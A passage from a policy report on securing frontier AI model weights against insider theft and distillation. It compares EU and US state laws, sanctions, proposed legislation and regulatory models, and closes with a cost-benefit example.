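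Xie and colleagues also traced scientists' movements through the addresses on their papers and found that growing numbers were returning to China. The China Initiative can't explain all of this, because the trend had started earlier, Chinese universities were offering better jobs and the pandemic disrupted careers.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence of lost research, though from a related campaign by the National Institutes of Health, which began investigating scientists with undisclosed foreign ties in 2018. They compared American scientists who had collaborators in China with similar scientists whose collaborators were in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group became less productive, especially in highly cited research, even though most of them had never been accused of anything.

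The failure of weak cases against professors is a poor argument against vetting engineers who have access to a frontier model's weights. Academics publish most of what they learn, so a professor with a second job in Wuhan may have few secrets to give away. An engineer with the weights could hand over billions of dollars' worth of work in one file.

### The case for closer screening

Supporters of closer screening point to past prosecutions. During the China Initiative, the Justice Department said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage cases alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law also requires Chinese citizens and organisations to help the intelligence services, which can put pressure on relatives who still live in the country. Supporters therefore see a link to China as the best available clue. In September 2024 the House of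 Representatives voted 237–180 for a bill to create a programme similar to the China Initiative, but it didn't become law.

The 80 per cent figure is the share of spies who work for China, which doesn't show how likely a Chinese-born employee is to be a spy. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 1,500 were born in China, and five of its staff are spies. Four of the spies were born in China and work for it. China is then behind 80 per cent of the espionage, but 1,496 of the 1,500 Chinese-born employees, or 99.7 per cent, are not spies. Treating birthplace as a warning sign would put all of them under suspicion and still miss the fifth spy, who was born elsewhere.

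The argument about relatives is stronger. An honest employee may face a threat that most of her colleagues don't, but she needs help more than suspicion. If she expects to lose her job for reporting that an official has visited her parents, she has good reason to keep quiet. A company would be more likely to hear about the threat in time if it promised to keep her employed, moved her off sensitive work temporarily if necessary, and put her in touch with the FBI.

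The law also limits how companies can voluntarily screen applicants. American employers generally may not reject someone because of national origin. Jobs that require a security clearance under federal law are an exception, but a company can't create that requirement itself. California also restricts when employers may ask about criminal records. A company that wants to screen more strictly than its competitors therefore needs to base its rules on the job rather than the applicant's background.

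### Judging what people do

A fair system would base checks on a person's role. Everyone with access to the weights would face the same checks, wherever they were born, and would have to disclose outside jobs, foreign funding and companies they own. Other staff would need fewer checks because they could steal less. Limiting access to a small group also protects the company from people who pass every check but later decide to steal.

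The company would then watch for conduct linked to theft, regardless of where an employee was born. In Ding's case, software could have flagged the uploads to his personal account, or the use of his identity card to open doors in California while he was logging in from abroad.

Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027. Its models would search these records for suspicious conduct by people and by other AI systems. This could catch a patient insider whose actions each look harmless. But the records would themselves be a valuable target, and staff who feel constantly watched may leave or find ways around the monitoring.

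Rules about conduct can still be applied unfairly. If managers investigate a Chinese engineer's late-night download but accept a non-Chinese colleague's explanation for the same behavior, they are judging by origin. A company could check for this by comparing how often it investigates different groups after the same type of alarm. It could also have someone outside the employee's team review each case before any punishment, and let the employee see and respond to as much of the evidence as secrecy allows.

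The same safeguards should apply when a government agency supplies the information. An employee who fails a secret government check needs at least a way to correct a mistaken identity and a reviewer with a security clearance who can examine the evidence on her behalf. Otherwise, a company would dismiss people based on findings the agency doesn't have to explain, and honest researchers would have good reason to work elsewhere.

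## What do binding laws require, and whom do they punish?

Companies adopted most of the protections described so far voluntarily, but the European Union and three American states now require developers of the largest models to adopt some of them. Separate American laws punish people and firms that steal or copy models, often by cutting them off from suppliers and banks.

### Europe's duty to protect the model

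Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must test the model, reduce its serious risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the buildings and machines that house it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, this applies whether the developer offers the model alone or inside another product.

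The Act doesn't define "adequate". The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in the details. The code is voluntary, as CSET points out, but Article 55 is binding, so a company that refuses to sign has to find another way to show that it complies. Meta refused in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

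A company that signs the chapter has four main duties concerning theft:

- It must write a "security goal" that names the kinds of attacker it intends to stop.
- It must adopt the listed protections, such as encrypting unreleased weights and checking the backgrounds of people who could reach them, or use alternatives that achieve the same purpose.
- It must explain to the EU's AI Office how its protections meet the goal, and supply any reports from outside security reviewers that confidentiality allows.
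- It must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it.

The code's security goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". A frontier developer could hardly claim not to expect attacks from foreign intelligence services, but the code doesn't name them or specify how well a company must resist them. A March 2025 draft was more specific, calling for at least RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, or an equivalent. The final code mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance a company might compare itself with.

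The code also excuses a company from protecting any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. This makes sense because a spy would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But a company's duty to protect an older model can therefore end when a competitor releases the weights of a better one.

The AI Office sees more than the public does. Signatories must give it the full report on each model and may redact passages only if national security law requires it. Anthropic withheld the caveats on six of its protections for model weights from its published risk report, but it couldn't cite commercial secrecy to withhold such details from the AI Office.

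According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement begins in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only since August 2026. There is no public record of a fine for poorly protected model weights.

### California, New York and Illinois

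California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties".

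This wording covers spies and dishonest employees, but it doesn't set any level of protection. In effect, California lets each company write its own security rule and then makes that rule binding. A company could promise to stop criminals, say openly that it can't stop a state, and still comply. If it promises more and doesn't deliver, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework.

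It is also unclear whether "unreleased" covers a model that a company sells access to while keeping the weights secret. Reading the word to mean weights that the public can't download would fit the law's purpose better, since spies want the weights of a popular commercial model as well as those of its successor.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required protection against unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors", the closest any of these state measures came to naming intelligence services. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced much of the bill with wording based on California's law. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1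 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and, unlike the other two, requires an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. How much an audit helps against spies will depend on what the auditor examines. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework can find violations but can't require the company to strengthen the framework.

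A developer can comply with several of these laws using one framework document. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists what the framework needs to contain under both SB 53 and the European code.

European and Californian law differ far more in their fines than in the duties they impose. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. The Californian fine is 0.005 per cent of revenue, less than the company might save by leaving out a single expensive security measure. The company would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine.

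The thresholds also have a weakness, because they are based on the computing power used in training. As developers find more efficient methods, they can build equally capable models with fewer operations. Some of those models may fall below California's threshold, even though spies would want them just as much.

### Who has to be told about a theft?

Suppose a large American developer discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that a spy has copied the weights of its best model. Nobody has been hurt. The developer sells the model in Europe and has signed the code.

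The developer must send a first report of the theft to the AI Office in Brussels by Saturday. It may not have to report the theft in California, because SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If the stolen model helps someone kill a person two years later, the developer would have 15 days from then to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's amended law gives less time, but its definitions draw heavily on California's, so it may not require an immediate report of the theft either.

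A federal securities rule also requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, unless the attorney general asks for a delay on national security grounds. This might force a company like Alphabet to announce the theft to its shareholders, but not to ask the FBI for help.

The developer would probably call the FBI anyway. But the European Union would have a clearer legal right than the American government to be told about the theft of an American company's model, even though American agencies are much better placed to find the spy. The easiest improvement would be to remove the words about death and injury from the part of California's definition that covers weights.

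### Duties that come with a federal contract

The government can also demand security as a customer. The Pentagon's standard contract clause on cybersecurity requires companies that hold certain unclassified defence information to follow 110 requirements from NIST and report breaches within 72 hours. Since November 2025, the Pentagon has been phasing in checks on whether contractors comply. The highest of the three levels of checks adds 24 requirements designed to protect against "advanced persistent threats", the usual term for skilled, patient attackers who often work for states. That level is the closest thing in American law to a security standard aimed at state hackers.

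However, these rules protect the Pentagon's information. A developer might run its model on a secure military network and keep the same weights on commercial servers for its other customers. The clause generally wouldn't apply to the commercial servers if they held no defence information, so a spy could steal the weights from them instead.

Congress tried to narrow this gap in the defence authorisation act for 2026. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys, covering insider threats, tampering, poisoned training data and theft, and to put them into contracts. The standards could do more against espionage than any of the state laws if they apply to the model weights wherever the developer keeps them. If they apply only to the copy the Pentagon uses, they will have the same weakness as the older clause.

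The House passed its version of the next defence bill in July 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a further programme in the bill, for tracking and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department. The programme would help the Pentagon learn about faults in the AI it uses, but it wouldn't require developers to protect their model weights.

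A contractor that breaks the rules can lose the contract. If it knowingly lies about its security to get paid, the government can sue under the False Claims Act for three times its losses. For a company with large federal contracts, these penalties are heavier than California's, but they don't apply to a developer that sells nothing to the government.

### Has Congress overridden the states?

By 5 December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that overrides state rules on frontier models. It left such a provision out of the 2026 defence act after objections from both parties, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). President Trump has challenged state AI laws by executive order, and Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, notes that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. But an order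 or a lawsuit against one state doesn't remove the rules in the others.

The most serious attempt began on 4 June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how developers build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

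The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, sets out the federal duties that might replace them. Developers of frontier models would have to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a combined bill that could reach a vote in December.

Trahan has since revised her version so that federal law would override only less strict state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Democrats will take control of both houses in January, which makes it more likely that any federal law will set a minimum and let states go further. For now, developers have to plan for New York's and Illinois's laws to take effect on 1 January.

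### Cutting a company off from American technology

The laws described so far bind the possible victim. The government's main tool against a foreign company that copies models is the Entity List, kept by the Commerce Department. Sending a listed company American goods, software or technology covered by the export rules requires a licence. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* reports that the department starts from a "presumption of denial" for companies added in November, so it usually refuses the licence.

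A listing places the legal duty on the company's suppliers, and a supplier that knowingly breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The listing doesn't freeze the company's money, stop Americans from buying its products, or order the company to do anything.

Commerce had reasons to blacklist several of the companies accused of distillation. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June an interagency panel had already approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and listings would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. But *Washington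 Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that no listing over distillation had followed by mid-October.

On 23 November Commerce did list Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. The department cited a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in chip smuggling, but no particular violation, which shows how little it has to prove. It didn't mention distillation. Alibaba called the decision "erroneous" and told reporters that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to the Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*.

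A Chinese analyst, Ma Jihua, complained in Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* that Washington was punishing presumed risks instead of proven conduct. His description of export controls is fair, because governments use them to prevent harm and don't wait for a criminal conviction. A listing is therefore weak evidence that a company did what officials suspect. Companies can contest some American blacklists in court. In October a federal judge ruled for Alibaba in its challenge to a separate Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies.

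Export controls can also restrict the company that the government is trying to protect. In June, the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models.

### Blocking sanctions

Blocking sanctions go further than a listing. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and freeze all of a named company's property that is in the United States or held by Americans. Americans then can't pay the company, sell to it, buy from it or host its services without permission. Foreign banks often stop dealing with it too, because they fear losing access to dollars. Someone who wilfully breaks the sanctions faces the same maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

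A second law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, requires the president to sanction foreign people and companies that knowingly commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy. IAPS wants Congress to declare that adversarial distillation counts as such theft, which would avoid a long argument about whether a model's answers are secret.

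The government already uses sanctions where it alleges ordinary theft. In October it sanctioned the start-up that Linwei Ding founded while working for Google. It didn't have to wait for the appeals in his criminal case to end, because sanctions don't require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### Prosecution

Prosecutors can send a thief to prison, which sanctions can't do, but they have to catch the person first and prove more than a sanction requires. In Ding's case, the trial judge threw out the jury's espionage verdicts, which carried up to 15 years each. The judge sentenced him to less than a year for ordinary theft, which carries up to ten years.

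China won't extradite its citizens to the United States, so American prosecutors usually have to wait until a suspect travels abroad. They caught Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, this way in 2018. He went to Belgium to meet a GE Aviation employee who was secretly cooperating with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested him. Belgium then extradited him to the United States.

Fraud charges might suit distillation better than trade-secret charges. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors could point to false names and disguised payments. The Supreme Court made such cases easier to bring in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), when it held that lying to win a contract can be fraud even if the liar doesn't intend the victim to lose money. A distiller who paid full price for every answer could therefore still be guilty. But prosecutors would have to show that the distiller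 obtained property, and no court has yet decided whether a model's answers count as property.

In June's executive order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize cases of computer, identity and wire fraud that involve AI. Pillsbury describes the targets as people who use AI to break into computers or commit further crimes after a break-in. That description is a much better fit for a state hacker who uses Claude to attack a bank than for a company that opens false accounts to train a competing model.

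### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main bill on distillation, H.R. 8283, would create a regular process for deciding which foreign companies to punish. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised use of a closed model to build or improve another one, where the user gets around access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer a user's purpose from the number and timing of requests, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule.

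Despite its title, the bill may not cover the most serious kind of theft, which is stealing a model's weights. The definition refers to "querying" a model, and a spy who breaks into a server and copies the weights hasn't queried anything. The government would have to rely on other laws to punish him.

After the bill became law, its process would run roughly as follows:

1. The Commerce Department and other agencies would have 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out such attacks, who had sold them accounts, and whether any government had helped.
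2. Developers could report attacks confidentially to Commerce, but wouldn't have to.
3. By day 210, officials would report to Congress and publish advice on detecting and preventing attacks. They would update Congress every year for three years.
4. They would also keep a public list of attackers, which could remain online for up to five years.
5. An interagency committee would vote, also by day 210, on adding attackers and their majority-owned affiliates to the Entity List.
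6. The president could impose blocking sanctions but wouldn't have to.

The original bill would have made the State Department the lead for the first and fourth steps. The House Foreign Affairs Committee gave that role to the Commerce Department when it approved the bill in April.

As introduced, the bill requires a vote on the Entity List only for attackers identified after the initial assessment is complete. A company identified during that assessment, as the six firms named in September's advisory might be, could avoid the compulsory vote unless officials identified it again in a later assessment. Congress could fix this odd gap by changing a few words.

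The public list would still matter, because agencies have so far released little evidence for their accusations. Just Security argues that a report to Congress with findings on each company would make it harder for Beijing or the companies to dismiss the matter. But the bill doesn't give companies a way to contest being listed, which is a weakness when officials can infer a company's purpose from patterns that honest heavy users sometimes share.

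The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the programme would need the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million through 2031. That seems very little for tracking campaigns involving tens of thousands of false accounts, though the intelligence agencies would presumably do some of the work within their existing budgets.

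H.R. 8283 was not yet law in early December. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Its supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, and congressional leaders have now approved three other China bills for the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. All three restrict exports of AI chips or the machines that make them. If H.R. 8283 doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

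A milder bill appeared in October. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for stopping them. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the standards.

### The case against sanctions

American cloud companies would have to do much of the enforcement of these penalties. If Commerce listed Alibaba's parent company, for example, a cloud provider would need to check whether a customer in Singapore was half-owned by Alibaba, perhaps through several other firms. The Congressional Budget Office expects the cost to the private sector to be far below $214 million a year because the bill would affect few companies. That estimate is reasonable if Commerce lists a small laboratory like StepFun, but it could be too low if Commerce lists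 Alibaba, which has subsidiaries and trading partners all over the world. Just Security acknowledges this burden and suggests reducing it with general licences and time to wind down existing contracts.

Critics can also doubt that an American penalty would matter much to a company in China. DeepSeek gives its models away, so it has few American sales to lose. A listing also wouldn't stop it from opening more false accounts through a reseller in a third country. The best reply is that Chinese developers still want American chips. IAPS cites reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia's most advanced chips, and argues that Commerce should consider distillation when it decides on chip exports.

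American chip policy has gone in the opposite direction for much of the year. By May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American AI chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending that chip model to China. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet.

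The government has also begun to restrict chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports new rules on remote access, issued on 16 November. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) reports that they took effect three days later and require licences for some shipments to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rules make chips harder to get for every large Chinese developer, including those that have never distilled an American model. They may slow distillers down, but they give an individual company no reason to stop, because it faces the same restrictions whether or not it distils American models.

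Sanctions could hurt Americans who use Chinese open models. Many businesses have built products on models such as Qwen because the models are free and can run on a business's own machines. An Entity List entry wouldn't normally stop this use, but blocking sanctions might, since they prohibit dealings in anything the blocked company has an interest in. A start-up that downloaded Qwen last year might not know whether it could keep using the model or install an update.

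The 1977 act provides a partial answer, because it doesn't let the president block trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. Lawyers could argue that published weights qualify, but no court has settled the question. The Treasury could remove the doubt by issuing a general licence for models that were already public. This would protect users while still cutting the developer off from American money, but the developer would also keep the popularity it may have gained partly through distillation.

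The hardest objection to answer is that presidents use sanctions as bargaining chips, which they couldn't do if sanctions were compulsory. Just Security considers this bargaining power an advantage because a president can offer to withhold sanctions if a company closes its false accounts and makes promises that others can check.

The argument depends on the president bargaining over distillation. In June the administration held back on DeepSeek to protect its wider relations with Beijing, and there is no public sign that it got any promise about distillation in return. American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese side defended it as standard practice and said it was open to acting on intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. A Chinese laboratory could reasonably conclude that its treatment depends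 more on trade talks than on its own conduct. A fixed deadline for a decision, with a published reason if the president doesn't act, would leave room for bargaining but make it harder to trade the issue away quietly.

China could also retaliate, as its commerce ministry threatened to do in September. American companies that depend on Chinese minerals or factories might then be harmed by a dispute that mainly benefits a few AI developers. That risk is a reason to start with the companies against which the evidence is strongest.

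### The laws side by side

| Law | Who is bound | What it demands against theft | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Adequate cybersecurity; reports of serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | A published framework that covers unreleased weights; a report if theft leads to death or injury | $1 million per violation |
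| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's and New York's; annual outside audits from 2028 | Set by the state statute |
| Pentagon cybersecurity clause | Contractors that hold certain defence information | NIST's security requirements; breach reports within 72 hours | Loss of contract; triple damages for false claims |
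| Economic espionage, section 1831 | Anyone who steals trade secrets to benefit a foreign government | No theft, copying or receipt of the secrets | 15 years and $5 million; for organisations, $10 million or three times the secret's value |
| Trade-secret theft, section 1832 | Anyone who steals trade secrets for their own or another non-owner's economic benefit | No theft, copying or receipt of the secrets | 10 years; for organisations, $5 million or three times the secret's value |
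| Entity List | Anyone who supplies a listed company with controlled items | A licence, usually refused | 20 years and $1 million |
| Blocking sanctions under the 1977 act | Americans and others who deal with a blocked company | Frozen property; no dealings without permission | 20 years and $1 million |
| H.R. 8283 (not yet law) | Federal agencies; people who deal with sanctioned distillers | An assessment, a public list and a vote on Entity List entries | Optional blocking sanctions, with the penalties above |

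## Do voluntary frameworks protect against state actors as well as binding rules?

No AI law now in force specifies which foreign attackers a developer must withstand, so a company that complies may protect its models no better than one that only keeps voluntary commitments. Stricter rules might protect models better, but nobody has tried them on frontier AI. The closest evidence comes from industries such as electricity and pipelines, which the United States has spent decades trying to protect.

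### RAND's comparison of four models

In their 2025 report for RAND, Mitch and colleagues compared four ways to get AI developers to improve their security:

- Enforced standards: Congress would let a Commerce Department body set security rules for developers of high-risk models. Those with the most powerful models would face inspections and hacking tests by government teams. The body could fine a developer or halt its training runs.
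- Authorisation for federal use: agencies could buy AI only from developers that had passed an outside audit. A developer whose model handled secret data would need the equivalent of SL5.
- Industry certification: developers would form a consortium to write standards, approve auditors and publish the results. Any company could stay out, but a member that failed could lose its certificate.
- Self-regulation with public-private cooperation: companies would choose their own protections, and the government would offer them standards, warnings, red teams and staff vetting.

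| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | How well it limits the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with cooperation | Low | Low | High |

Binding rules received better ratings, but the ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Mitch and colleagues studied existing American security regimes (seven according to their text, eight in a table), read earlier research and held 17 interviews between January and March 2025. The interviews were mostly about what help AI companies needed, and few interviewees worked at one. Some officials were reluctant to talk because a new administration was taking over.

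Mitch and colleagues also say they could not determine which approach produces the best security, because too little is public about how secure the regulated companies are. "High" therefore means that a regulator with legal powers could demand the most, not that such regulators have kept out more spies.

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American specialists to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The specialists were not very optimistic about the measures overall.

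### Electricity, chemicals and health care

In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The electricity industry responded by setting up a body, now called NERC, to write voluntary reliability rules. Some companies didn't fully follow the rules, and NERC couldn't enforce them. It eventually asked Congress for that power and got it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. NERC still drafts the standards, but a federal regulator now approves them and companies can be fined for breaking them.

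Electricity companies depend on each other, so one careless company can cause a blackout for its neighbours' customers. That is a good argument for binding every company, but a rule that prevents accidental blackouts may not stop a hacker. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the mandatory cybersecurity standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) still left out some recognised good practice. In 2024 American agencies confirmed that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into energy organisations, though they didn't say whether the mandatory standards covered the victims.

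Binding rules can weaken when the government does not maintain them, as happened with the rules for chemical plants. The Department of Homeland Security gave high-risk plants 18 security goals and let each plant decide how to meet them. By 2020 the department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years, and some plants told reviewers that the guidance no longer applied to them. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in 2023, which also ended compulsory checks of plant staff against a terrorist watchlist.

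In health care, a 1996 American law, HIPAA, requires more than a million organisations to protect patients' data. For years the health department mostly let them assess themselves, and when it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic protections. Between 2010 and 2023 the department lost 30 per cent of its investigators, although the law remained in force and reports of breaches rose. At one point it had 60 investigators, with at least 16,000 organisations for each. A regulator of frontier AI would have an easier job, because 60 inspectors could examine every leading developer closely.

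### Pipelines before and after the Colonial attack

Pipelines offer a more direct test, because Chinese state hackers attacked them while the security rules were voluntary. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took charge of pipeline security in 2001. For two decades it mostly relied on voluntary guidance, although it had the power to issue binding rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity*.

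TSA issued its first pipeline guidelines in 2011. That December, Chinese state-sponsored hackers began sending deceptive emails to staff at pipeline companies. By 2013 they had targeted 23 operators, according to CISA's *Chinese Gas Pipeline Intrusion Campaign, 2011 to 2013*. They got into at least 13 and narrowly failed at three more. The Record's *US says Chinese hackers breached 13 pipeline operators between 2011 and 2013* reports that investigators couldn't tell how far the hackers had got at eight others, because those operators lacked the necessary logs. These figures add up to 24 rather than 23, so the eight should probably be seven.

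Officials sent the affected companies technical warnings in 2012, but TSA kept its rules voluntary. In December 2018, GAO found that TSA had no process for deciding when to update them. E&E News' *Pipeline hack exposes federal holes in U.S. cyber oversight* pointed out that high-voltage electricity networks already had mandatory cybersecurity rules.

That same month TSA began offering companies detailed reviews of their computer networks. Stars and Stripes' *Colonial hack exposed government's light-touch oversight of pipeline cybersecurity* (2021) reports that in 2020 TSA asked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast, to undergo one. Colonial had still not had the review by 7 May 2021, when it discovered that a criminal gang had broken into its business network. The company shut down its 5,500-mile pipeline as a precaution, and petrol stations across the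 south-east ran short of fuel.

Colonial told E&E News that it "had many best practices in place". But the gang had used a stolen password for an old remote-access account that lacked multifactor authentication. A company can follow most of a voluntary checklist and still omit the measure needed to stop an attack.

TSA issued its first binding directive 21 days after Colonial discovered the attack, requiring pipeline companies to compare their defences with the guidelines and report any gaps. A second directive, on 20 July, required them to adopt specific protections, write a recovery plan and have their network design reviewed every year. Gordon (2021) told the Senate in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that the second directive was needed because the guidelines lacked some key protections.

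The government made the rules binding within weeks of a criminal attack that emptied petrol stations, though a state's earlier break-ins at 13 companies had not persuaded it to do so. Espionage rarely causes that kind of public disruption. If a foreign state copied a model's weights and used them quietly, there might never be a comparable event to force a change in AI security.

The case doesn't show that the binding directives worked better against China, because nobody has published a similar count of state break-ins at pipeline companies since 2021. TSA also remained slow at some tasks after it started issuing binding rules. In November 2024 it was still revising its 2010 plan for responding to pipeline incidents, according to ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog*.

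### Why a sensible company may spend too little

A company can take espionage seriously and still choose not to pay for the best protection. In an invented example, a defence costs a developer $500 million and halves the chance that a state will steal its best model, from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. The theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $20 billion, for example through cyberattacks made with the stolen model.

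The developer's expected gain from the defence is 10 per cent of $2 billion, or $200 million. That is $300 million less than the defence costs, so the developer doesn't buy it. But the expected gain to society as a whole, including the developer, is 10 per cent of $22 billion, or $2.2 billion, which is $1.7 billion more than the defence costs.

The government has to make up the $300 million difference to change the developer's choice. It could do this in several ways:

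- It could pay for part of the defence. A subsidy of just over $300 million would be enough, and people outside the company would gain $2 billion from it on average. Free red-team tests and staff vetting would also help, but only if they brought the developer's own bill below $200 million.
- It could fine developers that lack the defence. If a regulator always caught them, the fine would have to exceed $300 million. If it caught half of them, the fine would have to exceed $600 million.
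- It could fine developers only after a theft. The defence lowers the chance of paying this fine by just 10 percentage points, so the fine would have to exceed $3 billion. It would also do nothing if nobody discovered the theft.
- It could require the defence in federal contracts. The developer would have to expect more than $300 million in profit from those contracts, which at a 30 per cent profit margin means more than $1 billion in sales.

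If the developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, Europe's maximum fine would be $600 million. That would be enough to justify the defence if the developer thought it had a better than even chance of paying the full fine for lacking it. But regulators would first have to decide that "adequate" protection includes this defence. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, it would take more than 300 violations to have the same effect, and New York's fines are not much higher.

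Mitch and colleagues suggest larger penalties for their enforced model. In their example, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, reaching $300 million after 58 days. They suggest a cap of perhaps 2 per cent of revenue, which would be $400 million in the same example.

Federal contracts alone may be too small to persuade companies to buy defences against state actors. Egan, Michaels and Withers note in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that the Pentagon awarded leading AI companies contracts of $200 million in July 2025. Losing one would cost this developer less than buying the defence. A company that expected much larger government sales later might still buy it.

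The same arithmetic is a reason not to require every possible defence. This developer would voluntarily buy a $500 million defence if it cut the chance of theft by more than 25 percentage points, and society would gain from any cut above about 2.3 points. A rule or subsidy can therefore help only if the true figure is between the two. If the defence cut the risk by only one point, a rule would make the company spend $500 million to prevent $220 million in expected harm. Nobody can measure these effects precisely, so lawmakers can be more confident in requiring well-tested measures than in requiring SL5.

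### The case for voluntary frameworks

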